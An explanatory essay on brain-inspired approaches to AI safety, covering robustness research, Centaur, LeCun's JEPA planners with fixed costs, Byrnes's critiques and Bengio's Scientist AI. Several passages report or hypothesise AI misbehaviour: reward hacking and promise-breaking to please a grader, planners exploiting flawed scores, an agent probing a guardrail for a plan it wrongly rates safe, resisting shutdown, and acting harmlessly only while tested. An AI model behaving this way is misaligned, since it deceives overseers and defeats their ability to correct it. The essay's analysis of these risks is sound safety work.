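No set of test purchases can cover every request an assistant will get, so developers want a system that also handles inputs nobody has tried. People do this fairly well, and can recognise a dog in fog, in a cartoon or upside down. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) ask how engineers could build this robustness into AI systems, meaning reliable performance when inputs are unusual, damaged or deliberately misleading. Robustness is only part of stability, but researchers can test it directly by making a network more like a brain and counting its mistakes.

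### Borrowing robustness from brains

Mineault and colleagues review eight proposals, two of which aim directly at robustness. In one, researchers would record how neurons in an animal's sensory areas respond and train a network to predict those responses. They could then study this "digital twin" to learn how the brain copes with difficult inputs. About three hours of recording should be enough to explain 80% of the predictable variation in how a single neuron in a macaque's primary visual cortex responds to natural images. The estimate for V4, a higher visual area, is 26 hours.

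The other proposal is to fine-tune AI on brain recordings or detailed human judgements, so that it imitates how people reach an answer as well as the answer itself. The remaining proposals have other main aims. For example, the proposal to build minds from modules that people can inspect is mainly about interpretability.

The best evidence comes from image recognition. An attacker can change a photograph so slightly that no person would notice, and the network will label a chihuahua as a microwave with high confidence. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. Mineault and colleagues found four studies that used neural data to train or design image networks, and all four reported better accuracy on altered images.

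| Source of neural data | Alteration to the test images | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex | Random noise | 13–23% |
| 188 neurons in a high visual area of macaques | Adversarial | 10–21% |
| 102 neurons in the first visual area of macaques | Adversarial | 18–37% |
| 458 neurons in the first visual area of macaques | Common kinds of corruption | 9% |

These gains look large partly because most of the studies compared their networks with ordinary ones that had no defence. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the network on them. Mineault and colleagues compared the two approaches in a small simulation where a robust network stood in for the brain. With the least training data, a student network that learned only from labels classified 45% of attacked examples correctly. A student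 that also learned to match the robust network's internal activity got 62%, and one with adversarial training got 68%. Using both methods added at most one more percentage point, which developers could probably also get by doubling the computation.

Real brain recordings would be less helpful than this simulated brain because they are noisy. When the researchers added noise to the robust network's activity in a second simulation, the benefit of matching it shrank and eventually disappeared. They conclude that neural data offer a "rather narrow" direct path to robustness, though they hope a better understanding of the brain will inspire new methods.

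Later work suggests that robustness and similarity to the brain are only loosely related. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), several networks predicted brain responses about equally well, but small targeted changes to the input disrupted the standard networks' predictions. Adversarially trained networks held up better, and their responses to small changes were more like the brain's. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with two higher visual areas of macaques and found little similarity. The networks resembled one another and had become less like ordinary networks, but no more like the monkeys' brains.

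*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports that networks are more robust when they include variability like that of real neurons, whose responses to the same input differ each time. Engineers have defended networks by adding random noise since at least 2018, so the benefit may not depend on closely copying a brain.

### Which one is the odd one out?

Psychologists can compare how people and networks organise what they see by showing them three pictures, such as a lizard, a fern and a horse, and asking which is the odd one out. Most people would choose the fern, because the other two are animals. A network turns each picture into a vector, and researchers pair the two most similar vectors and treat the remaining picture as the network's choice. A network that relies on colour and texture may pair the lizard with the fern and leave out the horse.

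Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, use a closely related question, which is whether one picture is more like a second or a third. They define representational alignment as the share of these questions on which a network and people agree:

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of disagreements}}{n(n-1)(n-2)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures. Ten pictures give 360 questions, so 90 disagreements would mean an alignment of 0.75. This sense of "alignment" is unrelated to goals. Researchers can also collect a similarity score for every pair of pictures from each system and correlate the two sets of scores. This method, representational similarity analysis, works for brain activity too, because it compares the relations between items rather than the raw signals.

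Even early language models seem quite human-like on such measures. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Du and colleagues of 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 about 1,854 objects. The models' choices implied similarities between objects that closely matched those implied by people's choices. But models associate abstract words with quite different properties than people do, so a high score on one measure of human-likeness doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

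### A U-shaped relation

Sucholutsky and Griffiths wanted to know whether alignment of this kind is useful. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object by answering similarity questions about it, and a learner who would answer a share $\epsilon$ of them differently. The minimum number of answers the learner needs is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + \epsilon\log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)}$$

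If the two disagree on 10% of questions, the learner needs about 1.9 times as many answers as it would with perfect agreement. At 40% it needs about 34 times as many, and at 50% no number is enough because the answers carry no information. At 90% the figure falls back to 1.9, because the learner can reverse every answer if the disagreement rate is known. The theory therefore predicts that networks very similar to humans and networks very different from them will learn new categories from a few examples better than networks in between.

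They tested this on 491 image networks, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The most aligned networks learned best from few examples, and the least aligned generally beat those in the middle. Accuracy on difficult images showed the same pattern:

| Test images | Five most aligned networks | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that fool most networks | 45% | 18% | 30% |
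| Paintings, toys and other depictions | 54% | 42% | 50% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 40% | 30% | 37% |

The experiments match the theory only loosely. In the theory, the worst case is a network that disagrees with people half the time, but in the experiments the middle of the U is the average network, whose rate of disagreement may be different. The results are also correlations. Sucholutsky and Griffiths allowed for each network's ordinary accuracy, but they found that training on a larger set of images tended to improve both alignment and learning from few examples. Some of the networks' robustness may therefore come from better training that also made them more human-like.

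Alignment accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well networks learned from a single example. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures that people had judged. The BEiT family of networks had very low alignment but still learned well from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. They would rather have a network match the laws of physics than human intuition for problems that people are bad at, such as predicting how proteins fold.

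### Teaching networks human similarities

Changing how human-like a network is gives better evidence than comparing different networks. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, using a method called AligNet. They first adjusted the vectors of a large image network until its odd-one-out choices, and its uncertainty about them, were close to people's. They then used this "teacher" network to judge many new sets of three photographs, and fine-tuned other networks to reproduce its judgements.

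They tested the networks against new judgements from 473 people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original networks matched the majority choice 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After fine-tuning, they matched it 66% to 69% of the time. A single person matched the majority of the others only 62% of the time. The networks could do better because they had learned the typical answer, and individuals often differ from it. Fine-tuning also made the networks' uncertainty more like people's. On these questions, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

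The fine-tuned networks were also more robust. Learning from a single labelled picture per category improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Every network became more accurate on the natural photographs that fool most networks, by up to 9.5 percentage points, a gain comparable to those from the best methods designed for that purpose. The networks also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, as when a network trained on some dog breeds has to recognise other breeds as dogs.

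This is the strongest evidence that human-likeness can bring robustness. But the fine-tuned networks learned from a large and capable teacher, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths had found that learning from another network tends to improve both alignment and learning from few examples. The robustness figures compare each network only with itself before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from the human judgements rather than the teacher's other knowledge.

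The experiment also counts against the idea that human-like organisation requires a brain-inspired architecture. Fine-tuning alone taught the networks to place lizards nearer to horses than to ferns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a product of ordinary large-scale training, matched people's choices less often than the fine-tuned networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgement is full of flaws and contradictions, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

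### Centaur, a model of human choices

A system can also resemble people in what it chooses. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of the open language model Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The training data were written records of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In a typical record, someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and learns after each choice how many points it earned.

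Binz and colleagues tested how well Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not seen. They scored it by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual choice, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which means it typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (about 56%), and models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments scored 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur still predicted well when a familiar task about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* also reports that Centaur's internal states predicted the brain activity of people doing that task better than Llama's did, although the extra training used only behavioural data.

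In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) doubt that Centaur understands the experiments. They took the four tasks where it predicted people best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse, but they still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. With everything removed except the person's earlier choices, Centaur beat those models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat their last answer.

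The misleading order is weaker evidence than it seems. The record that followed it showed the person pressing other keys too, so a good predictor should have inferred that the person was not obeying the order. The trials that gave only earlier choices are harder to dismiss, since they contained no task to understand. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says that four tasks shift the burden of proof without refuting the wider programme.

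Some of Centaur's abilities are also less human. According to Science (2025), critics pointed out that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. A system that worked as people do would share their limits. Musslick (2025) explains how a model can predict people well and still not behave like them. A model that predicts one choice at a time is always given the person's real earlier choices, which keeps its predictions from drifting away from the person's behaviour, whereas a model acting alone has to build on its own earlier choices. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur alone on three tasks, and on one with two slot machines it averaged 54 points to people's 53, which is a good result but covers a narrow range of behaviour.

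*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that the same method could model any behaviour, including behaviour that does not come from people, so its success reveals little about how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that comparing outputs alone could rate a thinking system and an unthinking one as equivalent. This matters for robustness because two systems that reach the same answers in different ways may give different answers to an unfamiliar problem. For example, the network that recognises cows by the grass behind them agrees with people about cows in fields but fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

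### From perception to conduct

Very little of this research concerns what a system tries to do. Mineault and colleagues found one study that fine-tuned language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions, with no reported benefit, perhaps because there were too few scans. Brain scans of people listening to stories improved speech models, but only at tasks such as recognising speech. As of 2024, they had seen no clear demonstration that fine-tuning on brain data helps with a problem directly relevant to AI safety. They also knew of no one who had fine-tuned a model on brain recordings of people playing games, which might capture how people plan and cooperate.

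Binz and colleagues included moral decisions and economic games among the new tasks for Centaur, and it predicted people's choices in them well. But a model that predicts people's choices may not make the same choices itself. A copy of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke promises when it predicted that the grader would approve. It could also have predicted that most people would keep those promises, and still broken them.

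Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that representing the world as people do is a precursor to sharing their values. A sixteenth-century alchemist and a modern chemist would struggle to agree on what to do with a substance because they would see it as different kinds of thing. Similarly, more human-like vision could make a household robot safer by helping it recognise a toddler, but would not make it more honest.

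Human-like perception would not stop reward hacking either. Human judges rewarded the simulated robot for a successful grasp when it had only put its hand between the camera and the object. An automatic judge that saw exactly as they did would have made the same mistake.

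## Can a planner with a world model and fixed objectives be controllable by design?

Any system that learns what to do from rewards has a weakness if it can fool whatever assigns them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposes a design that relies much less on such learning. The system would keep its objectives in a fixed part of the program and choose each action by predicting its consequences. He argues that this would make the system controllable by design, whereas developers have to use further training to make a language model behave well.

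### The case against producing tokens

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, starts from how a language model writes. It produces one token after another, and each token has some probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is one in a thousand, a 100-token answer is correct about 90% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. LeCun concludes that language models are "doomed" without a major redesign.

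The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a wrong token. But a model that reasons in writing can notice a mistake and go back, and one that writes code can run it to find errors. If models couldn't recover from mistakes, they could hardly complete the long software tasks that METR tests them on.

LeCun's argument about safety is stronger. He wants systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In an April 2026 lecture, he added that almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that this might be dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). That claim is too broad, since the best language models can work out causes in unfamiliar systems. But an agent built on a language model can still act without first predicting the outcome, whereas a system with LeCun's design has to predict outcomes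 to choose an action when it plans.

### How the planner chooses an action

LeCun set out the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Suppose a household robot has to bring a knife from the kitchen to the dining table. A perception module estimates the current state of the room. An actor module proposes a sequence of movements, and a world model predicts the resulting states. A cost module scores those states, and the actor revises the sequence until it finds one with a low cost. The robot can then carry out the first few movements, look again and replan. Engineers call this model predictive control and have long used it in chemical plants, though usually with hand-written equations instead of a learned world model.

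The cost module consists of a hard-wired intrinsic cost and a trainable critic. The intrinsic cost scores "discomfort", such as hunger or pain, and can also include terms for the task. The actor can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, so the critic uses stored episodes to estimate future intrinsic cost. Another module, the configurator, adjusts the others to suit the task. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that learning cannot make the agent drift towards bad behaviour.

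One can write the planning problem as

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{H} C(\hat{s}_t) + V(\hat{s}_H)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \hat{s}_{t+1} = F(\hat{s}_t, a_t), \qquad G_i(\hat{s}_t) \leq 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and } t$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $\hat{s}_t$ is the predicted state, and $F$ is the world model. $C$ is the fixed cost, which includes the cost of being far from the goal, and $V$ is the critic's estimate of the cost after the last predicted step, $H$. Each $G_i$ is a guardrail, such as the robot arm's speed minus its maximum allowed speed.

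In LeCun's slides, guardrails are extra terms in the cost, while his company, AMI Labs, describes planning "subject to safety guardrails", which sounds more like the limits above. Suppose that carrying the knife close to a toddler adds 5 points of cost but saves time worth 8 points. The robot will take the short route if the guardrail is only a cost, but if it is a limit, the robot will go around, or stop if there is no other way.

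This design offers more control than a language model in some respects. An operator can give it a new goal without retraining it. Engineers can see which cost functions they have installed. The robot makes its plan before it moves, so another program could check the plan first. People might find the plan hard to read, though, because its predicted states are lists of numbers.

### Predicting what matters

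The world model has to learn from video how things move. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a 2024 language model processed in training. A model trained to predict every pixel would use much of its computation on details that nobody can predict. *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026) gives the example of leaves moving on a tree.

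LeCun's alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each image into a vector $z$. A second network, the predictor, takes the current vector and an action and predicts the vector of the next image. In a simplified form, training minimises

$$\lVert F(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda R$$

The first term is the prediction error. Minimising it alone can produce a useless encoder that gives every image the same vector, since prediction is then perfect. The second term, $R$, prevents this by penalising vectors that are not spread out, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Since the encoder and predictor learn together, the encoder tends to drop details that the predictor cannot predict.

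To plan, the system encodes a photograph of the finished task as a vector, then searches for actions whose predicted final vector is as close as possible to it.

### What these planners can do so far

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot video. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, it could then plan how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, without any training data from those laboratories or any reward for the task.

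Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained larger models on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. They gave a real robot arm only a photograph of the end result. The largest model grasped the object in 67% of trials, lifted it in 50%, and picked it up and placed it correctly in 27%. π0.5, a robot model that takes written instructions, did better at picking and placing (53%) but never succeeded at the lifting task. The comparison is loose because the two models had different training and kinds of goal. Performance improved fairly predictably with computation. In simulation, no model could push an object towards a target until its training had used about $10^{22}$ operations.

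Long plans are harder because each prediction builds on the one before, so errors compound, much as LeCun says they do in a language model's text. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) tested his proposed solution, a hierarchy in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below and gives it subgoals. In LeCun's example of a trip from his New York office to Paris, a high level plans to reach the airport, and lower levels work out how to leave the building and get a taxi. In a simulated maze that a four-legged robot had to cross, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation needed for planning. The paper also used recordings from real robots, but only to test plans offline.

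Other results come from simple benchmarks. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 98% success at pushing a T-shaped block and 87% at a task with a cube. These planners are still far from being able to run a household robot, and general-purpose language models lead Playground's ranking of robot-control systems.

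AMI Labs launched in March 2026 with $1.03 billion in funding. On its website, the company promises systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are "controllable and safe". FutureSearch's *When will AMI Labs first make a product* (2026) found that by late November the company had released no product, hosted model or official model of its own, though its researchers had published papers and code. The papers include *H-JEPA*, whose five authors all sign as AMI researchers, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026). The company hopes its technology will be in industrial use in 2027.

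These papers measure whether the planner reaches its goal, but they don't test the safety claim. The planners in *RoboJEPA* and *H-JEPA* minimise the distance to a goal or subgoal, and their planning equations contain no guardrails. If the goal is a photograph of a knife on a table, the robot can match it whether or not it brushed past a child on the way.

### A cost function for kindness

Steven Byrnes thinks LeCun's design leaves out its most important part. LeCun's paper says that the intrinsic cost determines how the agent behaves, but offers only a few phrases about how this cost would make an agent kind. For example, the cost might be low "when perceiving joy in nearby humans", but no sensor measures joy the way one measures a battery's charge.

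Byrnes therefore guesses that engineers would have people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby feels joy, is in pain or is praising the robot. The engineers would then train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost.

The resulting score could work exactly as trained and still reward something terrible. Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, for which they deliriously thank it. Because the robot is among people who seem joyful and praise it, it might get close to the best possible score. Byrnes does not claim that a robot would do exactly this, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to avoid everything like it.

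The score also has to generalise to scenes unlike any that people rated. Suppose it responds to happy people on a screen as it does to happy people in the room. The robot then has a reason to watch films of happy people, and perhaps to make its own. While editing one, it discovers that a certain change of texture makes the score jump, even though nobody in the film looks happier to a human viewer. The robot has found an adversarial example for the network it relies on. Playing the film on a loop does little harm in itself, but it gives the robot a reason to resist being turned off.

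The critic also has to generalise, because it learns from the robot's past costs but must judge plans that nobody has tried, such as using a technology the robot has just invented. If it wrongly gives a strange plan a very low cost, the robot has no way to tell that plan from a good one.

A planner that searches for the highest-scoring plan tends to find the mistakes in a flawed score, even when they are rare. Suppose the score is far too favourable to one plan in a thousand. A robot that picked a plan at random would meet such an error 0.1% of the time. If it compared 5,000 unrelated plans and chose the one with the best score, it would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one such error. More computing power would let it compare more plans, which would raise that chance.

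One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that the cost module would take the world model's vectors as input instead of raw video. Byrnes replies that this might ease the first generalisation problem, but people would then have to label internal states that they cannot easily read. The world model would also keep learning, so the meaning of its vectors could change while the cost module stayed fixed. If that happened, making the cost module immutable would give little protection.

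### Planners do exploit errors

Research on world models supports the part of this argument about search. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that planning repeatedly selects action sequences that the model's errors make look better than they are, whatever the search method. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how planning can push a model into states that were rare or absent in its training data, where small errors grow from step to step. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) treats failed plans as adversarial examples of the world model. Limiting the size of the actions removed only some of these examples. The paper also cites a case in which the true result got worse as the planner kept refining its plan, while the predicted result stayed good.

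LeCun's slides list planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem, but researchers have partial remedies. They can retrain the model on situations that the planner produces, or penalise plans on which several models disagree. Retraining works because the model's predictions can be compared with what happens. If the planner expected a cube to reach the shelf and it landed on the floor, the camera records the mistake. But if the robot's objective wrongly scores a plan as kind, it can also score the result as kind after the robot carries out the plan. Only people can correct that error, and they have to notice it first.

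A more general remedy is to penalise any plan that takes the system outside familiar situations. Byrnes thinks there is "a kernel of a promising research direction" here, but expects the obvious versions to prevent the system from learning new things or doing research.

### Would the guardrails hold?

Similarly, a guardrail protects people only if the world model's predictions are correct and the rule accurately describes the harm.

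The robot's rule might be "keep the blade at least one metre from any person". If the world model predicts that the toddler will stay at the table, a route two metres away satisfies the rule. If the toddler runs towards the robot instead, following that route could break the rule. LeCun's design can allow for this, because its world model can represent several possible futures and the planner can prepare for the worst of them, but only if the toddler running towards the robot is one of those futures.

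Hierarchical planning may make this harder. One of the simulated worlds in *H-JEPA* contained a distractor, an object that moved by itself and sometimes jumped to a new place. The higher levels kept the position of the object the system controlled but lost much of the information about the distractor, because they could not predict it far ahead. Losing that information is sensible when the distractor doesn't affect the route. But a toddler also moves unpredictably, so a guardrail at the level that plans the route might lack the information to check for one. LeCun would put guardrails at every level, so a lower one could still detect the toddler, but with less time to react.

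The rule may also miss some of the harm it is meant to prevent. The robot could obey the one-metre rule by leaving the knife on the floor where the toddler will find it. Its designers could add a rule about knives on floors, but no list of such rules would cover every danger in a house. A broad rule such as "do not hurt anyone" would require the computer to use a learned score for hurt, which the planner could exploit as it exploits the score for joy.

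Guardrails are most convincing when they limit something engineers can measure directly, such as speed, temperature or the force of a gripper. But these limits would be just as useful on a robot controlled by a language model.

### A modified design

Roman Leventov's reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes adding an Altruism Controller module. It would record how much each plan was influenced by social costs, such as other people's happiness, and by practical costs, such as energy and resources. Practical costs should normally dominate when a robot plans how to open a cabinet, and social costs when it plans a day among people. If practical costs had unusual influence on a plan, or the situation was new, the controller would make the system reconsider at a higher level or would reconfigure the actor.

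The controller might well catch a robot that planned its day around guarding its charger. It would be less likely to catch the robot with the film, because its plan gets its low cost from the score for human joy, and the controller would record the plan as altruistic. To catch this robot, the controller would have to detect that the situation was unusual.

Leventov also suggests training parts of the critic to judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, science and reasoning, so that the system would not depend on a single score for happiness. He admits that people disagree about these subjects, that networks may not be able to learn them this way, and that the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it. He adds that reinforcement learning from human feedback is not provably safe either. Byrnes answered that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinion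 counted.

### Safety by trial and error

LeCun does not think anyone has to solve all of this in advance. In his slides, he proposes solving alignment through trial and error and tests in sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software safely. He compares choosing objectives to lawmaking, and elsewhere has compared AI safety to the gradual refinement of turbojets and cars. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, even in people.

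There are good reasons to build these planners and correct their objectives as flaws appear. Current JEPA planners push blocks and move cups, so their mistakes do little harm, and engineers usually learn more from a working machine than from an imagined one. LeCun's intrinsic cost would be fixed once a system was in use, but engineers could correct it in the next version, much as legislators close loopholes after people find them.

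The comparison with turbojets weakens if the machine can tell when it is being tested and choose harmless plans until the test is over. It doesn't need a desire to dominate to do this, only a goal that its testers would otherwise rewrite. Byrnes also worries that if researchers finish every other part first, they may know how to build a capable and callous machine before anyone knows how to build a kind one.

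LeCun has not changed his mind after the incidents of 2026, which include OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called them "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. He may be right about the sandboxes, but his own plan for alignment depends on good ones. He also said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but the same would be true of a planner that minimises a badly written cost function.

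### Keeping the world model and removing the goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, would remove the goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "non-agentic" system called Scientist AI. It would build explanations of the world and answer questions about it, with estimates of its uncertainty, but it would not pursue goals. In the planning problem above, this means keeping the world model $F$ and removing the cost and the search for actions that minimise it. Without that search, the system would not select actions that exploit errors in the cost, and it would have no reason to protect itself.

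The main objection is that other people can turn the predictor into an agent. A short program could repeatedly query the system for which of a hundred actions would most increase a company's profits, and carry out that action each time. The more accurate the predictor, the more capable the agent would be. Companies would have strong reasons to build such an agent, because customers will pay more for a system that books a flight than for one that predicts what would happen if they booked it.

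Bengio and colleagues expect that some people will build agents despite the risks, and suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for them. It could estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability was too high. The guardrail would assess the agent's plans without sharing its goals, which is an improvement on a planner that checks itself. It would still need a sound definition of harm, and an agent that could submit thousands of plans might find one that the guardrail wrongly rated as safe. The operator could stop the agent after a few refusals, but an agent with a good model of the guardrail could search for such a plan before submitting anything.

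## Would a mind that works like a human's have human values?

Nobody knows how to write an objective function for kindness, but most people grow up reasonably kind without one. This suggests that if engineers copied the way the human mind works, the copy might come to care about people as people do.

### Reasoning from human psychology

Safety researchers often warn against assuming that a machine will think or feel as people do. Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, argued that the assumption is appropriate for an AI that imitates the essential computations of human cognition. They also gave a reason to expect some human motives in such an AI. Children learn so much from other people that drives promoting social interaction may be essential for developing intelligence, and the same drives could help make the system friendly. They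 proposed that engineers first copy human social instincts and then raise the system in something like a loving family.

If intelligence requires these drives, developers would have to include them to build an intelligent system, and would get some of the safety without extra work. Others consider a partial copy of the brain the worst choice. A reference entry on LessWrong compares it with two alternatives. A complete simulation of a human brain would reproduce human values closely, and a design made from scratch might be simple enough to allow theoretical guarantees. A partial copy may offer neither advantage, because its makers might understand the copied parts only well enough to run them.

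One of the four authors has since withdrawn the argument in an online comment, for two reasons. First, prosocial instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so even a fairly human-like AI probably won't have them. Second, people who have these instincts are not well aligned outside their particular social setting, which an AI would not share.

### A learner and a teacher in one brain

Steven Byrnes's model of the brain explains why a copy might lack the instincts. In *Two subsystems*, a post he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system, mainly the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It learns from scratch and has almost no knowledge at birth. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reflexes and drives, and it sends the learning system signals that mark things as good or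 bad. In reinforcement learning terms, it supplies the reward function.

Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains how similar learning systems can produce very different animals. A young squirrel learns to bury nuts because its steering system draws its attention to acorns, while a child learns to talk because the child's steering system draws attention to faces and voices.

Byrnes finds some support for his theory in comparative anatomy. The telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the main parts of his learning system, takes up 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's. Asterisk reports that a 2023 study found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes's theory would put many specialised instincts. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent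 hypothalamus that control aggression and parenting.

None of this proves that the cortex starts blank. According to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Tenenbaum and most evolutionary psychologists would probably say it doesn't. If the cortex contains innate knowledge, engineers who copied only its learning algorithm would leave out even more of what makes people human.

The theory also has to explain how instincts respond to learned concepts. A researcher who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, although evolution cannot have given the brainstem a concept of "scientist". Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors link such concepts to instincts. Each one learns to predict a particular steering signal from activity in the learning system.

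Babies, for example, laugh by instinct when they detect a little danger, such as tickling, but are otherwise safe. An assessor for laughter starts with inputs from many neurons, most of them irrelevant. Inputs that help it predict the laugh stay connected, and the others weaken. If a father grins before every tickle, the grin alone will begin to activate the assessor. Years later, the assessor may respond to an awkward remark at dinner, making the person laugh at a situation that the steering system could not have recognised by itself. Asterisk finds the theory promising but notes that Byrnes has not fully worked out its biology or algorithms, and that testing it would probably take large brain-mapping projects.

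### Copying the learner without the teacher

Byrnes sorts the drives that an AI could have into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Would developers include them? |
|---|---|---|
| Drives that intelligence requires | Curiosity; perhaps attention to people and language | Yes, because the system would not learn without them |
| Other human drives | Sympathy, guilt, fairness, hunger, awe, fear of spiders | Only if they find out how the drives work and choose to add them |
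| Drives that no animal has | Increasing a bank balance; inventing a better solar cell | Yes, because these are easy to write and do what the developer wants at first |

He expects developers to copy the learning system, add curiosity, and then reward whatever they want the product to do. The resulting system could be as capable as a person but have motives unlike any person's. For example, rewarding it for increasing a bank balance would work well until it became clever enough to hack the bank.

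The learning system would not supply better motives by itself. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. If its reward were always zero, it would keep making random moves and never "start fighting for justice".

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins has a similar picture of the brain but thinks an AI modelled on the cortex should not be dangerous, because the cortex, like a map, has no goals of its own. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone. A useful agent also needs a part that sets its goals, and its safety depends on that part.

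Byrnes's main evidence that intelligence does not require kindness comes from people he calls high-functioning sociopaths. They understand science and other people, carry out elaborate plans, and can correctly answer questions about what is honourable, but honour doesn't motivate them. Byrnes also cites an attempt to teach empathy to psychopaths, which only made them better at faking it.

This answers Jilk and colleagues only in part. Sociopaths grow up among other people and learn from them, and Byrnes thinks they have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. A drive to pay attention to people may well be necessary for intelligence, and Byrnes tentatively includes one in his first group. But a system could study people's faces and voices as eagerly as a child does without caring about them, and use what it learned to sell them things they don't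 need.

### Two routes to better motives

In *Two paths forward*, revised in January 2026, Byrnes describes two ways to give a brain-like AI acceptable motives. Engineers could copy the drives behind human social and moral feelings and let the system's goals develop from them, or they could decide what the system should want and design its reward function and training to produce that goal. He recommends research on both, because the two can be combined and nobody knows whether either is feasible.

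One advantage of copying human social instincts is that they already work in people, at least sometimes. Engineers might even improve on them. Byrnes thinks separate circuits produce compassion for friends and pleasure in other people's misfortunes, so engineers could strengthen the first and weaken the second, though he expects side effects.

Researchers still need to work out how the instincts operate and what they would do in a machine. Byrnes thinks they might realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour. The system would probably also lack a human body and a human childhood, and it could have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain. Because of these differences, developers can't rely on human behaviour to predict how it would act. They need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral motives,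 which Byrnes says doesn't exist yet.

The instincts also have to respond to the right things. In people, they seem to depend partly on innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving. Byrnes worries that an AI whose detectors didn't respond to people would care about them as little as people care about bacteria. If the detectors responded too readily, the AI might spend money on the welfare of teddy bears.

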